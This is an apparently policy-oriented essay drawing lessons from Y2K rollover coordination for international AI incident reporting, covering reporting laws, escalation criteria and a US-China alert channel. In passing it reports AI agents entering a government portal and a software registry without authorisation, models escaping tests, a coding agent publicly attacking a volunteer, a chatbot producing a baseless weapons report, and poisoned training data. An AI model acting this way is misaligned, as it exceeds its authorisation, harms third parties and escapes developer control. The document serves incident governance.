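Fixes to a hosted AI model are easier to distribute than software fixes were in 1999, because every user gets the corrected version without resellers having to pass on a notice. But other countries have to wait for one company to act and then take its word that the repair works. The Y2K practice of watching one another's tests would transfer well here. Testing institutes from several countries could agree on a test, run it before and after the repair, and share the result along with the model version.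 They would need to keep the inputs that trigger the fault private until the developer had fixed it, but could publish them much sooner than with ordinary software, because nobody would still be running the old version.

None of this would work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it or withdraw the copies they already have. Mogull expects open-weight models to eventually gain some of Mythos Preview's capabilities.

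## Watching the rollover together

By the last days of December 1999, the national coordinators had done most of the repairs they were going to do, and they needed a quick way to learn whether the repairs had worked. The IYCC built the Global Status Watch, a public website where each coordinator reported how the country's main services were running before and after midnight. The US government also monitored the rollover from a new centre near the White House, and NATO (1999) announced that its disaster response centre would monitor events around the clock for 45 countries. In Colorado, American and Russian officers watched missile-warning data together.

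### A customs failure in Rwanda

Rwanda's customs computers failed at the rollover because of Y2K. Staff switched to working by hand and planned to continue until March, when they expected new systems.

Rwanda's coordinator would have reported this in the same standard format as every other coordinator, which covered a country's services sector by sector. Howard, who described the system for the New Zealand news site Scoop shortly before it opened, counted eight sectors. Wolf's earlier list, in *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, has energy, communications, finance, government services and transport by air, land and sea, which makes five sectors, or seven if each kind of transport is counted separately. Eight is the better figure, because Wolf was writing in September, when the IYCC was probably still designing the form.

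Rwanda's coordinator gave each sector a colour. Green meant everything was working, yellow meant reduced capacity and red meant serious problems. A customs service without its computers would fit yellow. Anyone with an internet connection could look up the country and see the colour. If a failure had cut off Rwanda's internet access, the coordinator could have reported by phone or fax, which the IYCC had prepared in case the fault a country needed to report also stopped it from reporting online.

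A country with a problem it could not fix would turn first to regional networks of specialists in the affected sector. The G8 governments, the UN's emergency coordinator, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were part of a backup group that was ready to help if a failure was too much for one country.

Howard wrote that coordinators would report "in real time", but they seem to have had no fixed reporting interval, and a country's entry was only as current as its coordinator's last update. On 4 January Bruce McConnell, the IYCC's director, told a conference call that 142 countries had reported and that 74 of them had sent or updated their reports since people went back to work, according to minutes kept by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other 68 entries still described the holiday weekend, when most offices were shut. He reported only two outages: the Rwandan customs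 failure and a failed temperature gauge at an aluminium plant in Venezuela, which staff were running by hand.

The colours were also less precise than they looked. On 3 January McConnell announced "all green" reports from 135 countries, but in the same statement, reproduced in International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000), he described individual failures that his staff already knew about. Green evidently meant that people were getting the service, even if something was going wrong behind it. This suited one of the website's main purposes, preventing panic and rumours, because people checking whether another country had power did not need to know about minor faults such as a misprinted train ticket.

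Howard had expected 190 countries to take part. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, 159 did, so more than ten countries that had a coordinator never took part.

### New Zealand and Australia reach midnight first

New Zealand was the first industrialised country to enter 2000, and Australia's east coast followed two hours later. The US east coast was 18 hours behind New Zealand, not 17 as Wolf wrote. Midnight in New Zealand was 6 a.m. in Washington, when American officials began their watch, according to ATM Marketplace's *Info center on alert for Y2K glitches* (1999). The warning each place could give was as follows:

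| Midnight in | Hours before London | Hours before Paris and Berlin | Hours before New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Sydney | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| Tokyo | 9 | 8 | 14 |

In 1996 computers at the Comalco aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because their software did not allow for the leap year. Two hours later an identical plant in Hobart, Australia, failed in the same way. Clare Pinder, who ran New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Wolf the story as evidence that her country could act as an early-warning station. It is also evidence that a time difference does not help by itself. Within two hours, somebody in New Zealand would have had to know that Hobart had the same equipment, telephone the right person there and tell them what to do.

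Before the rollover, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) was setting up regional help desks, and Australia and Japan had chosen experts in electricity generation who could talk engineers elsewhere through a repair. New Zealand worried that people asking for news would swamp its telephone circuits, so the IYCC agreed to send visitors to copies of the country's Y2K website in the United States and Europe.

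Nuclear regulators had their own early-warning system, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the American regulator had developed. Howard reported that 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined. At 12.55 a.m. on 1 January, Spain's energy ministry learned of two minor faults, one in a calculation at the Garoña plant and the other in access to restricted areas at Zorita. It was just before 7 p.m. in Washington, so a regulator there who received the news promptly would have had about five hours before midnight to ask whether any American plant used the same software.

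Internet engineers also followed midnight westwards. About 30 people in a Japanese project collected reports from New Zealand, Australia and Japan, then from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Thailand. In *Y2KCC/JP Internet Operation Status Reports up*, kuniaki told a mailing list for North American network operators that the project had found conditions "very quiet". On 31 December, MPR (1999), the public radio network in Minnesota, broadcast reports that Japan and South Korea were functioning well and that New Zealand's financial sector had seen no disruption.

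New Zealand entered the year 2000 several hours before countries further west, so their governments and banks could replace some of their guesses with facts. The early reports were reassuring, but they could not rule out every failure. New Zealand has no nuclear power stations, so its rollover could not show how stations elsewhere would cope. Machines that kept Greenwich time would all reach 2000 at the same instant, and a payroll program might not fail until the end of the month. No serious failure occurred in the east, so nobody found out whether an engineer in Europe could have used those hours to prevent a similar one.

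### The Information Coordination Center in Washington

The US government ran its own Year 2000 Information Coordination Center rather than relying on the IYCC's website. The center occupied a building near the White House that the Secret Service had once used. Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* put the cost at $50 million, while Government Executive had reported about $40 million. About 30 people worked there in the autumn, and the staff was to grow to about 200 for the New Year weekend, with 24-hour operations from 30 December to 3 January.

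Information from federal agencies, states, local governments and companies went first to desks for government, finance, energy and telecommunications. Specialists there analysed it and passed it to John Koskinen, who led the American effort, and to the centre's director, the retired general Peter Kind. Kind had written templates for organisations to classify their operations as normal or as having minor or major problems.

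The word "normal" needed a definition. Koskinen pointed out that some computer is always broken somewhere, so an organisation that reported every fault would never be normal. He wanted the word to mean that systems were operating within agreed limits, which his staff were still working out when journalists toured the building. In early tests, some reports also went to the wrong place, and agency officials found that filing took longer than they had expected. The staff had time to find these problems because they knew when they would need the system. Someone designing a reporting form during an emergency would face the same problems with no time to fix them.

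More than 100 countries were due to report to the American centre. Unlike the IYCC, it could also get reports from US embassies and military bases abroad. If a government reported normal electricity while the embassy was running on its generator, the centre would know. Other countries had fewer people abroad to ask, and anyone who relied on the public website had to trust what each coordinator reported.

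Koskinen limited the centre to gathering, analysing and summarising reports, and left policy decisions to others. By 31 December, when its website received more than 3 million hits, the centre's staff had trained over 400 people in the American states and territories to use the reporting system, according to Nextgov's *Y2K lesson* (2000). The Federal Emergency Management Agency took over the system when the centre closed, so part of what the $50 million bought outlasted it.

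The IYCC's conference calls cost almost nothing by comparison, and they let coordinators talk to one another directly, which neither website could do. On the morning of 3 January, coordinators from ten countries told one another that they were all relaxing their monitoring and returning to more normal hours. A government nervous about being the first to send its staff home could learn that the others had found no reason to keep theirs on. The coordinators could also question one another about their reports, and the following day this explained the strangest numbers of the exercise.

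### Why Sweden and Japan found so many faults

In February the International Y2K Cooperation Center published a list of Y2K faults from around the world. Sweden had reported 87 and Japan 47. Most other countries on the list had reported no more than a handful.

Sweden reported almost twice as many faults as Japan, with about a fourteenth of the population, but nobody concluded that Swedish computers were especially bad. The list describes Sweden's reporting system as "comprehensive" and Japan's as "exhaustive". On the 4 January call, Japan's coordinator, Kaoru Ishikawa, said that institutions even in the remotest parts of Japan had to report any fault that might be related to Y2K, and he asked what the others had done. McConnell replied that most countries had probably asked only for serious faults, and that Japan might have had the most thorough system of all.

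Japan's total therefore included printing errors in 15 railway ticket systems and a fault, unrelated to power production, in a weather monitor at the Shika nuclear plant. Sweden counted problems with parking meters, cash registers and the computerised entrance to a sports centre. The United States had three entries, which did not include the failure of an American military satellite system, although the IYCC mentioned that failure in the accompanying press release. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom had no entries.

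These counts mainly measure how hard each government looked for faults, so it would be a mistake to rank countries by them or to treat their sum as the total number of Y2K faults. A country that wanted to appear well prepared could have lowered its count by asking fewer questions. The IYCC offered its list as a sample, and McConnell conceded that reporting minor faults was probably not the highest priority for most organisations.

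In one entry on the list, date-related problems cut telephone traffic between Zambia and Malawi until engineers fixed them. Officials had worried for years about failures between countries, but the list contained hardly any.

### The alert about dialysis machines

The IYCC's one global alert concerned a hospital kidney dialysis machine. On Saturday 1 January, staff in Scotland noticed that the machine's automatic disinfection feature was not working properly, which risked passing an infection from one patient to the next. The manufacturer was based in Sweden, and hospitals in other countries might own the same model.

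The news reached an international health care team led by Kate Priestly of NHS Estates, part of Britain's National Health Service, and the IYCC then warned its contacts around the world. The IYCC's February report dates the alert to 3 January, but McConnell told reporters that day that it had gone out "yesterday". Either way, officials on other continents knew about the fault within about two days of someone in Scotland spotting it on a holiday weekend. Britain's Medical Devices Agency also issued an alert. The IYCC knew of no injuries.

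On the next day's call, the British participant reported that all health authorities had been told about the machine, but that the problem appeared unrelated to Y2K. The IYCC seems not to have taken this as final. A month later it published a list of faults that included dialysis machines in Nicaragua and Turkey, and the accompanying press release still mentioned the ones in Scotland.

Sending the alert was right even if the diagnosis was wrong. A nurse in another country needed to know that the machine might not disinfect itself, and could act on that without knowing why. If the IYCC had waited until engineers agreed on the cause, the warning would have come days later, when patients might already have used the machine. A false alarm would have caused little trouble, since a hospital could check the feature or disinfect by hand.

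The alert also travelled by a different route from the colour ratings on the website. Scotland's hospitals were treating patients and its health sector was working well enough overall to be rated green, but specialists who talked to one another picked up the single dangerous fault.

### American and Russian officers in Colorado

One of the main dangers of Y2K, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, was that a false reading in a missile-warning system might start a war. If a date error made Russian screens show an American missile attack, or American screens show a Russian one, officers would have only minutes to decide whether it was real.

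The United States and Russia therefore ran a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado from 30 December 1999 to 15 January 2000. Officers from both countries sat together and watched missile-launch data from the American warning system, and the Russians had telephone lines to their commanders in Moscow. If the Russian system had reported an attack, those commanders could have asked their officers in Colorado what the American system was showing.

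Planning was under way by early March 1999. Later that month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Russia broke off military cooperation, including the Y2K talks. The two defence ministries did not conclude their agreement until September, less than four months before the rollover. Bosch cited Kosovo as an example of Y2K cooperation surviving political tension. That seems right for the civilian coordinators, but the military planning stopped for months and survived partly because the bombing ended in June. If the war had lasted longer or the rollover had come sooner, the joint watch in Colorado might not have happened.

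On 31 December, American sensors detected missiles that Russian forces had fired in the war in Chechnya. The missiles were no threat to the United States, and an American officer who was unsure about them could ask the Russians in the building.

The arrangement suited its purpose unusually well. A missile launch is a physical event that satellites can see and that both sides understand in roughly the same way. The United States already collected the data, and it gave up little by showing the Russians that it had not launched anything. Neither government had to reveal how its own missiles worked. Both also feared that the other would react to an attack that was not happening.

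### Watching for AI incidents

Little of the 1999 rollover watch would work for AI incidents in its original form. Governments could staff it because they knew which weekend it would be needed, but nobody could keep 200 people at their desks for years in case a model misbehaved. Countries also wouldn't get the 18 hours' warning that New York had after midnight in Auckland, because a model that people use over the internet can misbehave in both cities in the same minute.

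AI incidents also differ from Y2K failures in where the first sign appears. A coordinator in 1999 could learn that the power was off by asking the power company or looking out of the window. In the Australian case, the first sign was in OpenAI's records for 54 days before the company noticed it. If a Global Status Watch for AI had existed in July 2026, Australia would have marked its government services green in good faith, even though an intrusion had happened several weeks earlier.

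That is a serious objection to copying the colours. In 1999, green meant both that services were running and that somebody had checked. For an intrusion that breaks nothing, only the check matters. A board for AI incidents would need another colour, perhaps grey, for systems that nobody had examined. Most of the world would be grey most of the time, which would be less reassuring but more accurate. The board should not publish league tables of incidents, because the countries and developers that searched hardest would rank worst, as Sweden would have, and would learn to search less.

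When somebody chooses the date of a change, introducing it in stages can partly replace the warning that time zones gave. A developer could release a new model in one region before others, or first give it access to the live internet in a few supervised runs, so that staff could look for trouble before going further. An operator could do the same with a software repair by installing it at one site before the rest. The Comalco smelter shows that the delay between stages has to be long enough for someone to notice the fault, work out who else is exposed and reach them. Two hours would be far too short for an agent that breaks into a website without leaving obvious damage.

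The standard report carries over better to AI incidents. During an incident, a developer or government could fill in one short form for every country involved, saying when the activity began, when someone noticed it, whether it was still going on and what the model had been trying to do. The most valuable details would be those that let others search for themselves, such as the network addresses the agent used and the hours it was active. An administrator in a country that had never heard from the developer could compare these with the records of a government website. People would need to agree on the form and practise using it beforehand, since even the American centre, which had $50 million and knew the date in advance, had trouble with the wording and routing of its form.

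Scheduled calls would work almost unchanged for AI incidents. In the weeks after an incident like the one in Australia, the developer and every affected government could join a call at a fixed hour. Officials would not have to ask the same questions separately, and they would all hear a correction at the same time. The British remark about the dialysis machine shows how a call can correct an alert without anyone having to withdraw it. In quiet months the same people might speak for half an hour, mostly so that they recognise one another's voices later.

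Backup channels matter more for AI than they did for Y2K. In 1999 the IYCC feared that a country's internet connection might fail. In an AI incident, the connection might work but let the AI agent, or an attacker using it, read officials' messages. Telephones and fax machines on separate lines are cheap, and governments in 1999 thought them worth having for a single weekend.

The dialysis alert is the best template for the first message. It described a danger and named the equipment before there was agreement on the cause. AI developers may take weeks to work out why a model acted as it did, but a country whose website the model has entered can, once warned, change its passwords in the meantime.

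### What rival powers could look at

An AI equivalent of the room in Colorado would need data that both sides could see and were willing to share. Developers' logs would be the most informative data, but also the least likely to be shared, because they would reveal what a model can do and how its developer trains it, and the US and China are competing on both. The logs also belong to companies, so no general could decide to share them as the Pentagon shared its launch data.

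Rival countries might find it easier to watch the effects of an incident together. The Japanese engineers who followed the rollover checked whether networks in different countries were working, which required no secret information. Officials in a joint room could track large outages of cloud services, payment systems and internet routes in the same way. If a bank's network failed in one country, officials from both countries could at least agree on when the failure began and what else had stopped working. This would not show whether an AI agent was responsible, but it might keep one side from assuming that the other had attacked.

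Sometimes a government will know what caused an incident and want another government to believe its explanation. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a scenario in which an autonomous American weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered the weapon's actions. In another scenario, an AI system built in a third country starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and China calls the US because the two may have only minutes to respond together. The second scenario is closer to the situation in 1999 because neither government would be to blame and both would be at risk.

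In a harder case from the spring of 2026, analysts at the US military's special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the two countries' AI talks, attributes this account to CNN, which had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

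This is the closest AI has come to the kind of false alarm that the officers in Colorado were there to catch. Officers in a joint room would probably have missed it, because the error was in an American intelligence report that the US would not have shown to Chinese officers while preparing to board a Chinese ship. In Colorado, each side could check the shared data against its own. Only the US had the false information in this case, so it had to rely on its own analysts to check the chatbot's work.

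Technical staff on the telephone therefore seem more useful than officers in a shared room, at least at first. A shared room might make sense for a short period that both governments could foresee, such as a joint exercise.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have agreed to set up such a link. Their AI talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, after which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably helped, because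 the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their main quarrel over AI.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" wherever Beijing writes "AI", a term President Donald Trump dislikes.

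Bessent has since described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document explained who would staff it, what either side should do after an alert, or which incidents would qualify. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent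 says* (2026). (People were involved throughout the affair of the cargo ship, so how carefully they check matters as well.)

By early December, ten weeks after the agreement, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. The IYCC opened about two months after the meeting that called for it, but its task was easier because nobody expected it to carry news of a rival's mistakes.

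Previous links between the US and China give some reason for doubt. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, in the newsletter logogram, the telephone link between their defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered when the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The people who staff these lines also lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means.

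The embassy bombing happened in the same year as most of the Y2K coordination. China did not answer the hotline that spring, but the IYCC's list from the following winter includes faults at Chinese hotels and businesses and in Nanjing's taxi meters. The comparison is loose, because the bombing killed people and a faulty taxi meter is not embarrassing to report. Still, it suggests that officials will keep exchanging routine technical news when their leaders are not speaking. A channel used every month for small notices would be more likely to work in a crisis than one reserved for emergencies.

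In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similar arrangement, in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together. They model it on the two militaries' long-running talks about safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The Y2K coordinators' calls met all three conditions.

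A country that receives a warning also needs someone who can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise a response, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". In 1999 the national coordinators could act on warnings because each ran a programme at home as well as answering calls from abroad. A duty officer at the US Treasury who received a notice about a Chinese model would need to know which American agency could examine the model that night.

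Even a good channel between the United States and China would leave out nearly every other country. Most of the companies that build advanced models are in those two countries, so many warnings would start in one of them. But a third country such as Australia would receive an alert sent through the channel only if one of the two governments chose to pass it on.

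## Deciding which AI incidents other countries must hear about

In January 2000, national coordinators filling in the Global Status Watch form only had to establish whether the service in each sector was working. They might disagree about how much trouble deserved a yellow rating, but they could telephone the railway to find out whether the trains were running. Someone reporting an AI incident must first decide whether what happened counts as one. Nobody has suggested that the Services Australia portal stopped working in June 2026, so a coordinator using that form would have had nothing to report.

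Most of the rules for deciding which AI incidents to report are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test.

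### What the laws require

Under the EU AI Act, a reportable event is a "serious incident". This means any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). These results are close to the OECD's four kinds of harm, but the Act sets a higher bar because most of them must be serious.

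Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful models. These companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has published a template for these reports and says that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

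The Act does not define "undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts the longest deadline at 15 days. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and public databases.

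Article 73 contains a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to choose between job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) covers only these high-risk systems. The incidents of 2026 mostly concern the general-purpose models covered by Article 55.

California's law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". Gomez and colleagues note that it sets thresholds for the worst outcomes at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to actual harm. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts even if no harm results. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but allow less time for reporting.

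| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials (the Office of Emergency Services for the 15-day report) |
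| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State officials |

Article 55 does not name any government outside the EU as a recipient, and Fischer and Presta mention no duty in the American laws to warn a foreign government. If a company's agent entered another country's website, the company could therefore meet every deadline in the table without telling that country. An official in Brussels or Sacramento might pass the news on, but would not have to.

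The deadlines are short enough to be useful. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the intrusion did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the American deadlines would probably not have applied. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The state's attorney general investigated anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* also describes a letter of 3 August in which 15 state attorneys general asked the company to preserve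 its records of the incident. These officials could act because OpenAI had announced what happened, and without an announcement nobody outside a company knows what to investigate.

### Whether the EU could require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

The disagreement is partly about harm. Fischer and Presta write that the incident arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice supports the Commission, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches makes sense only if such a breach can be a serious incident.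 OpenAI signed the code, so it would have had some trouble arguing otherwise.

The harder dispute is about unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that duties such as incident reporting may therefore not apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous it is. In Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a similar point. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

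The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That reading fits the law's purpose better, because an agent can break into a company's servers whether or not its developer meant to sell it. But the Act itself contains the research exclusion, and judges, not the Commission, will ultimately decide what it means. Herbosch and Bastians think the Act covered the Hugging Face case but doubt that it will cover every later one.

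OpenAI's own practice has varied. In May 2026 its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and independent security researchers later reported that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI also did not report that its models had turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, but Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be.

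Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office sent formal requests because it judged that the documents both companies had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, noted that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

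Until someone settles these disputes, each company decides for itself whether an incident is reportable. OpenAI reported the incident that it also announced publicly, but did not report the one that outsiders uncovered.

### Eight tests and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether written escalation criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight of their own, chosen from 27 candidates in AI law and in the rules for public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety:

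1. **Causation.** Was AI a cause of what happened, and how sure is anyone of that?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing rule exclude this kind of incident, as many rules exclude military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
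5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

Assessors mark an incident "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate, if it meets the immediate-escalation test, regardless of the harm so far. They also escalate incidents that have caused severe harm and spread across borders. They mark a revealing near miss, or a cross-border incident with milder harm, as an "alert", which calls for sharing information or helping a country that lacks the means to respond. They discard all other incidents.

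The researchers then walked ten incidents through the criteria, asking what evidence would have been available at each stage. Five escalated. They were an espionage campaign in which attackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool, the Grok deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, a set of Russian influence operations that used AI to write fake news, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda in the data that AI models learn from. (In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated that network's claims 33 per cent of the time.)

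Two incidents led to alerts. At Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project.

The three discarded cases include some of the gravest on the list. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which fell outside the scope. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect that danger but had not caused it. "Discard" therefore means only that the incident gives other countries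 nothing to do under an AI incident system. The police may well think it calls for action.

Ten incidents is a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The Grok and chatbot cases show how much room there is for disagreement. Both reached level 3 in several categories of harm on the written scale, but neither reached level 4 in any. The researchers escalated them because they grouped many small cases and judged the total to be severe. That judgment seems right, but the scale has no rule for adding up different kinds of harm, so a government that wanted to avoid embarrassment could have rated both at level 3.

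### Four causes of missed incidents

The exercise also revealed four weaknesses in existing rules. The most basic is that they don't require a report until harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model give someone useful advice on making a weapon, but not see what that person does next. Whoever sees the harm will probably not know about the advice. Public health rules avoid this problem by listing a few diseases, including smallpox, that a country must report to the World Health Organization after a single case. Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate-escalation test on that list.

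Judging cases one at a time misses harm that builds up across many of them. An assessor might rate one of the Grok images level 2 or 3, and would rate the next one the same, however many thousands followed. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding cases together.

Some legal thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To know whether it has breached EU laws on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of those breaches in its own data. California's thresholds are much clearer, but so high that many incidents fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would meet neither the 50-casualty threshold nor the $1 billion one.

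The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, known as DORA, take a middle course. Their thresholds for a computer failure include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above 100,000 euros. Firms must also add together failures with the same root cause. A bank can check most of these thresholds against its own records within a day or so.

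Not all of DORA's measures would suit AI. Counting affected clients would have missed the Australian intrusion, because the portal's users lost nothing they would have noticed. Checking whether an incident affects at least two member states is more promising. A developer can usually tell from network addresses which countries' systems its agent has touched, long before it understands why the agent went there.

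The last weakness is treating continuing harm as a single event. If chatbots are making some users' mental illness worse, that harm has no start or end date and crosses borders all the time. A rule requiring a report whenever harm crosses borders would apply constantly, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level.

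OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, about 500,000 people, are at risk. That share could serve as a baseline. If it rose to 0.1 per cent among the same number of users, about 214,000 more people would be at risk. A reporting threshold of, say, 0.08 per cent would have triggered a report well before then.

But companies do not yet measure the same thing. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, with the share rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can compare that figure with OpenAI's or add the two together. National counts of Y2K faults were hard to compare for the same reason. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that developers agree on categories, then measure continuously, and only then set tolerances.

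### The Australian portal under the eight tests

Gomez and colleagues finished their study before the Australian intrusion became known. The answers below apply the study's criteria to the public facts, but they are not the study's findings.

| Test | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Yes: OpenAI says its agent entered the portal | High |
| Scope | Included, unless officials accept an exemption for unreleased models | Disputed |
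| Immediate escalation | Possibly, if this was a loss of developer control | Low |
| Pattern | Probably: OpenAI's agents entered other systems during tests and training that year | Moderate, since the causes may differ |
| Harm | Some, but well below level 4 | Fairly high |
| Spread | Yes: Australia could repair the portal, but needed an American company to check the agent's logs | Fairly high |
| Irreversibility | No sign of permanent damage that affected other countries | Moderate |
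| Near miss | Yes: the agent's behaviour could affect websites in any country | High |

The result is at least an alert. It would be an escalation if the intrusion counted as a loss of developer control, but the criteria do not settle whether it does. OpenAI had not authorised what the agent did and did not notice for 54 days, which sounds like a loss of control. But nothing public suggests that the agent resisted being stopped, and OpenAI could presumably have ended the run at any time. The ten original cases offer little guidance. The coding agent that attacked a volunteer led only to an alert, although the researchers had classed it as a loss of control, while the espionage campaign led to an immediate escalation even though people were directing the model.

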